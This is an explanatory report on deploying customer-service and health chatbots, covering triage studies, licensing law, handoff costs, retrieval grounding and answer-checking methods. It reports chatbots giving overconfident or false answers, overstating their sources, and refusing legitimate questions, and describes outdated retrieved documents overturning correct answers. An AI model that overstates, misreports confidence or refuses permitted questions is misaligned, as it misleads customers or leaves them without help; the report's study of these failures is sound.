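### Correct advice that people misread

The models in the Oxford trial suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Participants chose among them hardly better than chance, since 39% of the conditions in their final answers were right. A reply that contains the correct answer alongside two wrong ones passes many tests, but it may be no use to a worried person at home.

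How confident an assistant sounds doesn't help users spot its wrong answers either. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots asked to rate their own confidence answered "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they had classed as less urgent.

Advice can also include a condition that the reader overlooks. "See a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if your blood sugar is above 250" is sensible, but it works only if the patient notices the second half and can measure her blood sugar. This matters a great deal for the most widely reported finding about health assistants.

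### Do current assistants miss emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, in January 2026. The following month, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai reported that the assistant recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. The test used 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The assistant recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes. But when a message played down the symptoms, its advice shifted strongly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

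The 52% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from only four of the 60 cases, all of them asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The original test also required the assistant to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

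Researchers gave the same 60 cases to six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the answer format. The results on the four emergency cases changed substantially.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, without the test instructions | Free text | 35% |
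| A patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |

For every miss in the last row, graders placed the reply in the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". But the replies about ketoacidosis told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't measure them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 replies to all kinds of cases rated 20 as safe.

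The evidence does not support the claim that health assistants send half of all emergencies away, or the conclusion that the newer models have solved the problem. With the original prompt, the newer models chose an acceptable level of care in 81.8% of all 60 cases, no real improvement on ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same cases. They recognised ketoacidosis every time, in every format, when the case included laboratory results. They usually rated an asthma attack described only by its symptoms as less than an emergency, although the reviewing doctor doubted that it was an emergency.

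The replies full of "if" are harder to judge than you would think from either side's percentages. They are good advice for a patient who reads them to the end and follows them. But Bean's participants lost track of correct suggestions in much simpler conversations, which is a reason to doubt that most people will do this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which the patient can answer the assistant's questions, but they didn't run it.

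### Chatbots that sound licensed

People normally need a licence to give medical or legal advice for a living, and several American states have begun to apply that idea to software. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that develop or deploy AI to use titles or phrases implying that its health advice comes from a licensed person. Nevada passed a similar rule for mental health care in 2025. In August 2025, Illinois went further and banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

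California's rule covers what a chatbot claims to be, much as the Hamm case was about titles that two doctors did not hold. It doesn't require the advice to be right. A chatbot that never claimed to be a dietitian could comply and still give users the calorie targets that Tessa gave. The Illinois approach prevents more bad answers than California's, but it also prevents good ones.

Plaintiffs have also sued under older laws against unlicensed practice, so far with little success. An Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that the service had harmed it. The Federal Trade Commission had more success challenging the company's advertising. Its 2025 order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer. In March 2026 the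 insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Nippon Life was her opponent in that dispute and had to pay lawyers to respond.

Under these laws, general information is usually the safest thing for an operator to offer without a licence, because advice on one person's case looks like professional practice. Yet the studies of patients suggest that an assistant becomes more accurate when it asks about the individual and fits its answer to her. An operator that keeps its assistant vague to avoid breaking the licensing laws may therefore leave more users with the wrong answer. Passing such questions to a licensed professional avoids this conflict, if one is available.

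### Compared with no advice at all

Defenders of medical and legal chatbots argue that critics compare them with an attentive professional, when many users would otherwise face a long wait or get no help. Before the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed its telephone helpline, staff and volunteers could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and it could take six to 11 days to answer a message, KFF Health News reported. Many small businesses can't afford a lawyer for a question about tips.

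There is good evidence that a chatbot can help more than no treatment. The trial of the scripted Tessa chatbot assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, the women with the chatbot worried slightly less about their weight and shape, and their odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times those of the women on the waiting list. The chatbot had no measurable effect on depression or anxiety. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports small to moderate improvements from another chatbot among people waiting for treatment.

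However, both chatbots used fixed scripts, so the trials are evidence for the kind of system that Cass had replaced, not for letting a model write its own advice to the same patients.

The Oxford trial is still the fairest comparison for language models, and it is unfavourable to them. Its control group could use other sources of help, as most people with an internet connection can, and did at least as well as the groups given a model. Google's more recent results make it plausible that a current assistant that interviews its users would beat a search engine. Breda and colleagues cite accuracies of 20% to 40% for older online symptom checkers, well below what their own system achieved, though on different cases. But all five of their groups used the assistant, so we can't tell from the study what the participants would have done without it.

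The balance also depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with no answer, the assistant has to be right more than 80% of the time to help people on average. For a question about which form to file, the harm may be small, so a lower rate may be enough. For diet advice to people with eating disorders, an operator would want a far higher rate, and MyCity's disputed 85% to 93% would be alarming.

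An average also doesn't show which users get the wrong answers. The people with the fewest alternatives have the most to gain from a free assistant, but they may also be the least able to notice when it is wrong. New York's auditors found that small changes in word order could keep a user from getting the answer, and warned that this might most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

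The argument from scarcity is weakest when the operator creates the scarcity. NEDA told its helpline volunteers in March 2023 that it would move towards Tessa, and it was still planning to close the helpline when Maxwell's screenshots appeared. It later said that closing the helpline and moving to Tessa were separate decisions. Either way, people who could reach a human, though slowly, were about to lose that option, and within days the chatbot was gone too.

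## Choosing which questions the assistant answers, quotes or hands to a person

NEDA's users were about to lose access to a person for every kind of question. Most operators can be more selective. An airline's assistant may be good enough to answer questions about suitcase sizes but not about refunds after a death, and the airline can treat the two differently from the first day.

### Listing the questions

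The best place to start is the record of what customers have already asked, in emails, chat logs, phone notes and complaints. Records of payments that staff made to settle complaints are especially useful, because each payment probably followed a misunderstanding that cost somebody money.

These records have gaps, because a patient may be too polite to ask a clinic's receptionist whether the doctor is a specialist but will happily ask a chatbot. So the operator should also list the decisions that cost customers money, such as buying, cancelling or letting a deadline pass, and consider what someone would want to know just before each one. Aesthetify could have found the question about its directors' titles this way, without waiting for a complaint.

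Each entry on the list should be narrow enough to have one answer. "Can I get my money back if I fall ill and cancel before departure?" is about right, whereas "Refunds" is too broad. If the answer still depends on a fact about the customer, such as the type of ticket, the entry should name it so that the assistant can ask. The patients in the Oxford trial often left out relevant details, and airline passengers probably will too.

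The operator then uses the records to estimate how often customers ask each question, and tests the assistant to estimate what share of its answers will be wrong. To estimate how much harm a wrong answer would do, the operator can look at past claims, and can also read the rule and work out what a customer who believed the opposite would lose.

No list will be complete, so the operator also needs a default for questions that aren't on it. A cautious default is for the assistant to answer only if the search finds a relevant passage, and otherwise to offer to hand the question to a person.

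### Four ways to handle a question

The assistant can give a free answer, which the model writes in its own words, ideally from the operator's current documents. Free answers work best for unusual wording and follow-up questions, but they also give the model the most opportunity to make things up.

With a fixed approved text, an employee writes the answer in advance and the software shows it word for word. The model only chooses which text to show. As with T-Tech's older bot, the text may still be wrong or may not fit the customer's case. Each text therefore needs a named owner who hears about changes to the rule it describes. If the operator lets the model reword the text to sound friendlier, the customer gets a free answer instead of the approved text.

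A lookup takes the answer from a system of record, the database that the operator treats as correct, such as an airline's booking system. A passenger who wants to know whether her ticket is refundable gets more from a lookup than from an explanation of fare types. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should put the date or amount into the reply, since models sometimes fabricate prices and confirmation numbers. A lookup fails if the record is missing or the customer can't prove who she is.

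A handoff to a person suits questions that call for a decision, such as whether to waive a fee.

One question can need two of these methods. For a bereavement refund, the assistant could quote a fixed text that states the rule and the deadline, and an employee could then decide the claim.

### The sum for two questions

Suppose an airline gets 400 questions a month about bereavement refunds. Its assistant answers 2% of them wrongly, and each wrong answer costs the customer C$650, about what Moffatt recovered in damages. The eight wrong answers cost customers C$5,200 a month. Staff could answer all 400 questions for C$2,400, at C$6 each, so handing them to staff is cheaper.

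The same airline gets 20,000 questions a month about baggage allowances. The assistant answers 1% of them incorrectly, and each wrong answer costs C$5. The 200 errors cost C$1,000 a month, while having staff answer the questions would cost C$120,000.

| Illustrative case | Questions a month | Wrong answers | Loss from each | Monthly cost of errors | Monthly cost of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
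| Bereavement refunds | 400 | 2% | C$650 | C$5,200 | C$2,400 |
| Baggage allowances | 20,000 | 1% | C$5 | C$1,000 | C$120,000 |

In general, staff are cheaper than a free answer when

e × L > s

where e is the assistant's error rate, L is the loss from one wrong answer and s is the cost of having a person answer one question. The number of questions drops out, because it multiplies both sides. For bereavement refunds the break-even error rate is 6/650, or about 0.9%, so an assistant that improved from 2% to 0.5% would win. For baggage no error rate is high enough, since an answer from staff costs more than a wrong answer does.

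This assumes staff are always right, which they aren't. If they gave the wrong bereavement answer 0.5% of the time, that would add C$1,300 a month, for a total of C$3,700. They would still be cheaper than the assistant until their error rate reached about 1.1%.

The other two routes may be better than both. If a fixed text cut the error rate on bereavement refunds to 0.2%, the remaining loss would be C$520 a month, plus the cost of keeping the text up to date. Here the number of questions does matter, because writing a text or building a lookup costs about the same whether ten people use it or ten thousand. Baggage errors cost only C$1,000 a month in all, so a lookup that cost C$20,000 to build would take at least 20 months to pay for itself.

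The estimates don't have to be precise. The baggage decision would be the same even if the error rate were fifty times higher. The bereavement decision is closer, so the airline should test more before relying on the result.

### Where the sum misleads

The C$650 is the customer's loss, and the airline pays it only if she notices, complains and wins. If one wrong answer in ten led to a successful claim, the airline would pay an average of C$520 a month, well below the C$2,400 for staff. An airline that counted only its own costs would let the assistant answer and leave passengers to pay for the errors. The calculation is a fair guide only if it covers everyone's losses, including those of people outside the conversation, such as the tenants of landlords who asked New York's chatbot about housing vouchers.

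Errors that deny customers something are particularly easy to miss. A passenger who is wrongly told she can't have a refund may accept it, and then there is no complaint in the records the operator uses for its estimates.

Rare and severe harm is a harder problem. A pharmacy's assistant might get 1,000 questions a month about combining medicines, and a dangerous answer might do C$500,000 of harm. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the expected cost is C$50,000 a month, far more than the C$6,000 for staff. If the rate is one in 100,000, the expected cost is C$5,000, and the assistant looks cheaper. The pharmacy would have to check tens of thousands of answers to tell these rates apart, and many people would object to putting a price on the injury at all. It makes more sense to decide in advance that a pharmacist will answer these questions, whatever the expected cost. In an emergency even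 a handoff is too slow, so the assistant should show a fixed message telling the person to call an ambulance.

The error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen separately or all at once. A rate of 2% suggests that eight passengers a month get a wrong answer, but if the airline changes its bereavement rule and leaves the old page online, nearly everyone who asks may get the same wrong answer, and 400 of those would cost C$260,000.

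### The cost of refusing too much

Making the assistant decline more often after a bad error can easily cost more than the errors did when wrong answers cost little. If the baggage assistant refused 10% of its questions, 2,000 people a month would go without an answer. If half of them phoned, the calls would cost C$6,000, six times as much as all the wrong answers about baggage. Some of those who didn't phone would pay for a bag they could have carried free.

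New York's chatbot also turned away legitimate questions, and an operator that measures only wrong answers would count that as an improvement.

Using a single level of caution for the whole assistant is therefore a mistake. Under the break-even rule, the airline should let the assistant answer a bereavement question only when its answer has more than about a 99.1% chance of being right, but a baggage question even when the answer is quite uncertain. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed uses the same reasoning, but here the customer's actual loss sets the penalty for a wrong answer. However, the model's own confidence is a poor estimate of whether it is right, so the operator should rely mostly on the error rates it has measured for each kind of question.

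### How a handoff fails

The sum also assumes that a question sent to staff reaches someone who can answer it. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary by Markus Brinsa in Chatbots Behaving Badly, retells an anonymous comment on New York City's rulemaking website. A pharmacy had phoned a customer for information it needed to fill a prescription. The customer had to yell at an automated phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message with that information. The customer didn't want to speak to a person and would have been satisfied with a voicemail inbox.

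Such systems survive partly because companies measure them by containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Operators like this measure because higher containment means lower staff costs. But a customer who gets her answer and one who gives up both close the chat without reaching anyone, so both count as successes. An operator that rewards containment alone has no reason to make the route to a person easy to find.

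Staff who take over from the chatbot need the authority to fix the customer's problem. An Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot's mistake to Moffatt, but he still had to go to a tribunal to get compensation. For each question it routes to staff, the operator should decide who may approve a refund, up to what amount, and who handles cases above that limit.

A handoff also fails when the employee doesn't receive the conversation. The customer has to explain everything again, which is annoying, but more seriously, the employee doesn't know what the assistant has already told the customer. If it promised a refund within 90 days, the employee needs to see the exact wording, because that promise may be why the customer bought the ticket. The employee should get the full transcript along with the customer's records. A summary written by the model can save time, but it may introduce errors.

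The biggest limitation is that most handoffs depend on the customer asking for one. The woman who fell ill before her flight received a clear and friendly answer, so she had no reason to ask for a person, and a "speak to an agent" button would not have helped her. The airline would have had to decide in advance to send questions about illness to staff or answer them with an approved text.

### New York City's proposed rules

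On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against what it calls customer service "doom loops". According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, the rules would apply to any company that does business in the city and to any system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication, including old-fashioned phone menus.

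New York City's proposed rules would require a company to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, explains that failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice. The rules would also make it illegal for a company to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or erroneous information.

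The draft rule on reaching a person is looser than some headlines suggest. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people to a human quickly when a chatbot can't help. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, the draft presumes that a company offering no route to a person is breaking the rule, but lets the company try to prove otherwise. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company may offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address, a contact form, or a callback with a stated timeframe.

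Companies would also have to count, at least once a year, how many conversations ended without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a sensible check on the first, because a customer who comes back within three days probably didn't get what she needed, but it leaves out customers who gave up for good. Companies could tell from the logs whether a customer reached a person, but not whether that person fixed the problem.

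Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. These fines would barely affect a large airline unless the city counted each affected customer as a separate violation. The department scheduled a hearing for 19 November and plans a transition period once the rule takes effect.

The city calls the proposal the first of its kind in the country, although California's governor had signed a related law, AB 1609, three weeks earlier. That law requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request or schedule an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Customer Service Wait Times*, puts the revenue threshold for these businesses at $500 million. The right begins on 1 January 2027, and the appointment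 must come within one business day, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). California's law sets a clearer time limit than New York's proposal but leaves out smaller companies.

New York's draft goes further in one respect by treating incorrect information as a possible violation in itself. But the words "repeatedly and unreasonably" probably exclude a single false answer about a refund. An operator could follow both sets of rules and still mislead the woman with the ticket.

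### Warnings and AI labels

Sundaram reports that most of the chatbot laws American states have passed so far require companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. If Quinn had identified itself as AI, Giacomelli might have been slower to assume that an employee had approved the price. But customers also need to know whether the chatbot's answer is right, and they can't learn that from the disclosure.

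She can't learn that from a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" either. If 2% of answers about bereavement refunds are wrong, the same warning appears above the 98% that are right. After reading it, she knows that errors happen, but the chance that her own answer is wrong is still 2%. She can ignore the warning or check every answer with staff. If all 400 customers checked, the airline would pay the same C$2,400 for staff as it would have without the chatbot, and the customers would have wasted their time using it.

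Experiments suggest that warnings can change how much people rely on AI, but are much less effective at getting them to rely on it at the right times. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic puzzles and estimation tasks. The participants answered once, saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, and others saw it in a form meant to make them think harder. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally no better at judging when to follow the model.

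Warnings attached to particular answers look more promising. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. The impersonal phrase "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Neither experiment involved customers with their own money at stake, and someone who badly wants a refund may be less willing to doubt good news.

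Expressing doubt helps only if the assistant does so when it is likely to be wrong, and the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were confident even about the emergencies they misjudged. The rulings from Hamm and Hangzhou suggest that disclaimers are also an uncertain legal defence.

The operator can write a better warning than the model, because the operator's list already shows which mistakes are expensive. A passenger who mentions illness could see a fixed line above the reply: "Vouchers are only available if you cancel before departure. Please don't miss that deadline while you wait for a decision on a refund." This line tells her what to do before the flight leaves, so it protects her even if the reply is wrong.

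## Keeping answers true to the current policy

If an airline lets its assistant answer baggage questions in its own words, the answers need to match the baggage rules in force that day. Grounding and answer checks can help, but only if somebody keeps the source text correct.

### From a document to an answer

Before any customer asks a question, grounding software splits the operator's documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and builds a searchable index of them. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) built such a system from an online encyclopedia of the video game Minecraft, splitting 2,642 pages into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters each.

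The system searches the index for each question in two ways. A keyword search finds passages that share words with the question, and an embedding search finds passages with a similar meaning, using the same kind of vectors as the topic filters that take the least compute. The system merges the two rankings and keeps the top five passages. For questions that the encyclopedia could answer, those five included the passage with the answer 91% of the time, and the model did not receive that passage in the other 9% of cases.

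The software then inserts the passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite the passage behind each statement. Citations let a reviewer check an answer quickly, and simple software can reject a citation to a passage that doesn't exist. But the cited passage may not support the statement, as Magesh and colleagues found with legal research tools.

### An outdated page

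Suppose the airline extends a claim period from 30 days to 60 and leaves the old page online. The search may return either version, because both are almost equally similar to a customer's question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same numbers to illustrate this similarity.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document leads a model to give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly unaided. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. For each question a model answered correctly, they then gave it a document with the old guidance. In one experiment, this turned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers wrong, and 37% of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document,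 the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models are also vulnerable, and a single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

This makes the choice awkward, because telling a model to rely on its source text is also the best-known way to stop it inventing things. An operator should still give that instruction for questions about the operator's own rules, since the model seldom has another source for them, but the source pages then have to be correct.

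### A rule without its exception

Splitting a document can separate a rule from its exceptions. Ryanair's refund policy begins with a broad rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later part lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to let board. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues found that their software turned the two parts into contradictory rules. The result would be worse if a search returned only the opening passage, because the assistant would confidently deny a refund that the passenger was owed.

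The simplest remedy is to rewrite the source so that each rule and its exceptions fit in one passage, even if that means repeating some text. The model can still misapply an exception in that passage. In the errors Zhang and colleagues examined on policies with exceptions, models often reacted to one phrase that resembled the exception and missed the context that ruled it out. For example, a passenger who mentions a doctor's appointment is not necessarily too ill to fly.

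Search can also return the right kind of rule from the wrong organisation. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), the search retrieved a West Virginia bill for a question about laws in Virginia. An airline whose website includes its partners' conditions could easily have the same problem.

### Gaps and embellishments

If the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer with unsupported claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two models on three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. With no instruction on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. A short instruction to answer only from the material, and to say when the material didn't cover something, reduced these figures to 0% and 6%. The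 test had only 30 cases, but an operator can add such an instruction in a minute.

Search doesn't always stop a model from answering when it lacks the answer. Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about Minecraft features added after the system's copy of the encyclopedia was made. The models could use their own knowledge as well as the passages they found, which often covered closely related things. On average, the models admitted that they lacked the answer in 56.4% of cases, up from 17.1% without search. Allowing up to two more searches reduced the figure to 46.4% and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions. The extra passages may have given the models more material for a wrong answer, although the experiment couldn't isolate the cause.

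Some models denied the existence of things they were asked about. For example, Qwen3 32B said the game had no copper horse armour, which is a real item newer than the model's sources. An airline's assistant could similarly tell a passenger that a voucher scheme that opened last week doesn't exist, and she might throw her voucher away.

The subtlest error is an answer that states something more strongly than the source does. Even when instructed to stay within the material, Mohammadi's models turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. Similarly, if an assistant changes "may receive a voucher" on a refund page to "will receive a voucher", it has made passengers a promise. The measured error rate depends on the grader. One model judge flagged unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts, while a stronger judge flagged them in 17% of the same answers.

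### Keeping the source in order

Pages usually contradict each other because a rule was copied to several places and only some of the copies were updated. A refund rule, for example, might appear on the refunds page, in the frequently asked questions and in a leaflet. An operator can prevent this by keeping one master text for each rule, with a named owner, as with the fixed approved texts. Other pages should link to the master text or draw on it automatically.

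The owner also has to settle what the rule means, because better search can't resolve an ambiguity in the policy itself. An and colleagues found that Ryanair's policy offered a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it.

Every rule should have a date when it starts to apply and, once the operator replaces it, a date when it stops. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the guidance was current the first time and superseded the second. When the prompt gave only dates, the models' answers changed little. When it also stated when the guidance stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A line such as "This rule applies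 only to tickets bought before 1 April 2026" should therefore help far more than "Published in March 2024".

Keeping the wrong version away from the model is safer still. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested search on successive versions of software manuals and British laws. Ordinary search mixed up the versions. Organising the collection by version and searching only the relevant one raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. A plain filter on version labels can achieve most of this gain. On the software manuals, it reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a more complex graph of the same versions.

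Favouring the newest document is a weaker fix. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, it reduced errors from outdated pages by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but it could make answers worse when they were wrong. The newest rule may also be the wrong one for some customers. If the airline changes its terms in April, a passenger who bought her ticket in March may still be entitled to the old terms. The assistant should look up the purchase date, then search only the rules that apply to tickets bought on that date.

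The operator should remove from the index any text that no longer applies to anyone. Taking the page off the website may not be enough, because the index can hold old PDFs and saved versions. *ContextNest* (2026) warns that a search covering a document store's whole history may return superseded versions alongside current ones. The operator should keep an archive for disputes where the assistant can't search it.

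### Checking the draft claim by claim

An answer check first splits the draft into separate factual claims, then compares each claim with the source text and labels it. The instructions printed in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) use four labels: supported, contradicted, unsupported and ambiguous. They also require short quotations as evidence.

The false refund reply contains at least three claims: that passengers who can't fly for medical reasons get a full refund, that they must upload a doctor's note, and that they have 30 days from the travel date. If the search returned only the general refunds page, which doesn't mention illness, all three are unsupported. If it also returned the voucher rule, that rule contradicts the first claim. When a reply is split into claims, each condition has to stay with its claim. "You can have a voucher if you cancel before departure" is one claim, and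 cutting it at the "if" would make the first half false.

The check can then send the draft, have the model rewrite it, or withhold it and hand the question to a person.

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 answers, of which 200 are false, and a check catches 90% of the false answers but wrongly flags 3% of the true ones. The check catches 180 false answers, misses 20, and flags 294 of the 9,800 true answers, so only 180 of its 474 flags, or 38%, are right. If the operator withholds every flagged answer, the share of false answers among those it sends drops from 2% to about 0.2%, but 294 customers lose a correct answer.

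The flags become less reliable as the assistant improves. With only 50 false answers in 10,000, the same check would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 299 true ones, so roughly 13% of its flags would be right. Staff who review the flagged answers may start to approve them without checking.

### Small checkers and language-model judges

The cheapest method is to use an entailment model, a fairly small model that classifies whether a source passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. A separate language model can also be used as a judge. It is usually slower but handles context better.

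*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents and labelled by experts. It measured AUROC, the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. Even after training on the task, DeBERTa, a small text model of the kind often used for entailment, scored 81.6% on answers to questions, 63.0% on summaries and 49.0% on text written from data tables. GPT-5.4-mini, with no special training, scored 88.8%, 82.0% and 86.8%. The best checker, a small language model the team trained as a judge, scored over 91% on all three. An operator with enough labelled examples of its own could probably train a small judge that beats a larger general one.

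Scores also vary a lot between subjects. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on eleven sets of claims using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects. Qwen3-32B, used as a checker, averaged 77.6%, but its scores ranged from 90.0% on one set to 60.2% on a set of expert questions. For a consumer-law chatbot, the detector in *HalluDetect* (2025) scored 68.9% on F1, which combines precision and recall.

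Modest error rates per sentence add up over a whole reply. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from summaries, and the most accurate judge disagreed with those labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. The least accurate judge disagreed on up to 28.6%. If a judge misjudges one sentence in ten, and the errors are independent, it will misjudge at least one sentence in 41% of five-sentence replies.

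Some of these disagreements come from errors in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases in which two models agreed with each other but not with the original label. The reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in another. Judges may therefore be somewhat better than their published scores, at least on those collections.

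### Rules turned into logic

A third method translates the policy into formal logic and uses a program called a solver to work out what follows from it. A language model first turns the document into variables, such as whether the passenger cancelled before departure, and rules that connect them. People can correct these rules before the assistant goes live. For each draft answer, language models translate the customer's circumstances into premises P and the assistant's statement into a conclusion C.

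If M stands for the policy's rules, the solver tests whether

M ∧ P ⊨ C

An answer is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the rules and premises are all true. It is invalid if the rules and premises imply that the conclusion is false. Otherwise, the answer could be true or false depending on unstated facts, and the solver can give an example of each case.

The method works best when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy below face value. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to get in. The solver found that it is if she buys $15 of credits for $9, which brings the total to about $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly judged the chatbot's answer correct.

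The weak point is translating sentences into logic. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a small model specifically for this task, and its first attempt matched the correct formula only 44% of the time. An and colleagues' system, which AWS sells as Automated Reasoning checks, reduces the risk of mistranslation by having three language models translate each answer and accepting a translation only if all three versions have the same meaning. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker that gives no verdict when its tests are inconclusive.

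AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. But the company's own researchers tested the system for a paper, using 563 questions and answers, three times each. Across the three runs, it approved 10 of the 558 answers it should have rejected and only 169 of the 1,131 it should have approved (14.9%). The paper's 99.4% is for soundness, defined as one minus wrong approvals divided by all decisions, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%.

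The same paper tested several rival methods. The table applies its error rates to the illustration of 10,000 answers.

| Check | False answers sent, of 200 | True answers held back, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative check above | 20 | 294 |
| AWS logic check | about 4 | about 8,340 |
| Three language-model verdicts, all required to agree | about 11 | about 6,630 |
| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | about 18 | about 4,410 |
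| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for consistency across several responses | about 42 | about 1,340 |
| MiniCheck, an efficient claim checker | about 70 | about 1,530 |

The real checks all wrongly flag far more than 3% of true answers. The benchmark is harder than most customer service, because its answers depend on conditions and many of the bad ones are good ones with a condition missing. The researchers also made the errors mechanically, and they were testing their employer's product. An operator should still be suspicious of any supplier that quotes a catch rate without the matching false-alarm rate.

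People improved the logic check by spending several hours reviewing and correcting its rules. On 62 test items about Ryanair's policy, it then approved 20 of the 44 valid answers, up from 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. About two-thirds of the items had been available during the corrections, so it could do worse on new questions.

The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The check works only in English and ignores anything the policy's variables don't cover. For example, it might approve a late homework submission supported by a fake doctor's note if no variable records whether the note is genuine. It also reports findings without blocking anything, so the operator's own software has to handle each answer. The check makes most sense for a few complicated, high-stakes rules,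 where answers that are held back can be sent to a person.

### Rewriting a flagged answer

Deleting the unsupported claims is the simplest repair. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three repairs on 916 flagged answers. Deletion removed the most unsupported content, while having a model rewrite the claims preserved more of the answer. The study did not measure which version was more useful to readers. According to the paper, a system can improve its score just by deleting more. For example, if a customer asks about a refund and deletion leaves only the airline's apology, the answer contains no unsupported claims but doesn't address the question.

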